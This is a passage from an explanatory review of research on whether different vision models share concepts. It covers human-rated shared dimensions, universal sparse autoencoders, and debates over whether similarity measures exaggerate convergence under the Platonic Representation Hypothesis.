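Online workers looked at the 64 images with the highest values on each of 1,059 representative dimensions and judged whether the images shared an object or idea, a visual appearance, both or neither. They found no theme in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with only 4% of the most shared, 80% of which involved an object or idea. The workers sometimes disagreed, but an analysis by object category, which did not rely on their judgement, gave a similar result. Differences between categories accounted for 78% of the variation in values for the most shared tenth of dimensions. For the least shared tenth, 71% of the variation was between different pictures of the same kind of object.

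Removing a widely shared dimension damaged the reconstruction of a model's similarities about as much as removing a rare one, so the shared dimensions were not a larger part of what the models represented. Models therefore agree most on the dimensions that people can name, but those dimensions leave much of each model unexplained.

Mahner and colleagues also looked for features of the models that could predict how much they shared with others.

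| Factor | Models compared | Effect on the average score |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 models trained to classify ImageNet | No significant difference |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 101 models | Correlation of −0.04 |
| Number of parameters | All 162 models | Correlation of 0.08 |
| Size of the training set | Six models trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and six on its larger version | No significant difference |
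| Training task | 23 ResNet-50s trained on different visual tasks | Higher for recognising objects and scenes than for geometric or pixel-level tasks |

None of the first four factors had a reliable effect. This doesn't prove that they never matter, and the architecture comparison is too uncertain to rule out a moderate effect. The task made a difference, although all the ResNet-50s in that group had low scores. A separate model trained only on faces also shared less with other models than similar models trained on varied objects did.

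The researchers suggest that widely shared dimensions reflect the visual world rather than the design of any model. In support of this, models with higher average scores better predicted both the activity of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex and people's judgements of which of three objects was the odd one out. But people chose the tasks these models were built for, and the photographs show everyday objects that people have names for. Both choices could favour human concepts, so the same pattern might not appear with other kinds of images.

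#### Why these are not shared units

The similarities depend only on the distances between images, so randomly rotating the activations of all 162 models would leave every score unchanged. In AlexNet, a random rotation removed most of the concepts detected in individual units. The study is therefore good evidence that models share some concepts, but it does not show whether they share units. A dimension for animals might correspond to one unit in one model and to hundreds in another.

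### One set of features for several models

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan and colleagues, 2025) also looks for shared concepts without requiring shared units. An ordinary sparse autoencoder works on one model, while the universal version learns a single set of features for several. It converts activations from one model into feature values Z, then uses these values to reconstruct the activations of every model:

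Â⁽ʲ⁾ = Z D⁽ʲ⁾

where Â⁽ʲ⁾ is the reconstruction for model j and D⁽ʲ⁾ contains that model's direction for each feature. Suppose a feature is active for wheels. In one model its direction might consist almost entirely of one unit, while in another it combines forty. The feature has the same value in both cases, so a researcher can compare the models without matching thousands of separate features afterwards.

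This approach is better suited to finding shared concepts than to measuring how much models share. Training favours features that help to reconstruct several models at once, so the method is partly responsible for finding many shared features. Anything specific to one model is more likely to appear as reconstruction error than as a separate feature. Mahner and colleagues learned each model's dimensions separately before comparing them, so their training did not favour dimensions that matched across models.

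### Whether similarity measures exaggerate agreement

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is a broader claim about shared concepts. It holds that models become more alike as they grow, even when some process images and others text, because they approach a common statistical description of reality. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) objects that larger models can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned.

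Deeper models can appear more alike simply because they have more layers to compare. If researchers report only the most similar pair of layers, two 12-layer models give them 144 pairs to choose from and two 48-layer models give them 2,304, so the highest score will tend to rise even if every similarity is due to chance. Wide layers can cause a similar problem, because a limited set of images may not be enough to reveal that two large sets of activations are unrelated. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) draws the philosophical conclusion that some reported alignment may reflect a growing number of possible spurious correlations rather than a shared reality.

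Correcting for chance affects some measures much more than others. According to the summary in *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), it largely removes the increase with model size in centred kernel alignment, which compares all the similarities between images at once. The increase in neighbour overlap remains. Neighbour overlap is the fraction of an image's closest neighbours that are the same in two models. If six of the ten images closest to a photograph of a husky are the same in both, the overlap is 0.6.

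Two models can place the same images close together and still organise images differently overall. For example, both might place huskies next to other sledge dogs, while one places dogs as a group near wolves and the other places them near sofas. Gröger and colleagues therefore limit the claim of convergence to local neighbourhoods. Shi and colleagues argue that the two sides are partly using different standards, because the Platonic hypothesis is about a very strong form of agreement, while the evidence for it comes from neighbour overlap, which is a much weaker form.

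The objection is weaker against Mahner and colleagues' results. They used one layer and 50 dimensions for every model, corrected for chance by shuffling the images, and found no increase with size to explain. Dravid and colleagues' controls address much of the same problem in their 2026 counts, but not the question about axes. The objection applies more strongly to the 2023 search for Rosetta Neurons, which compared every channel across all layers and did not report how many matches untrained models or shuffled images would produce.
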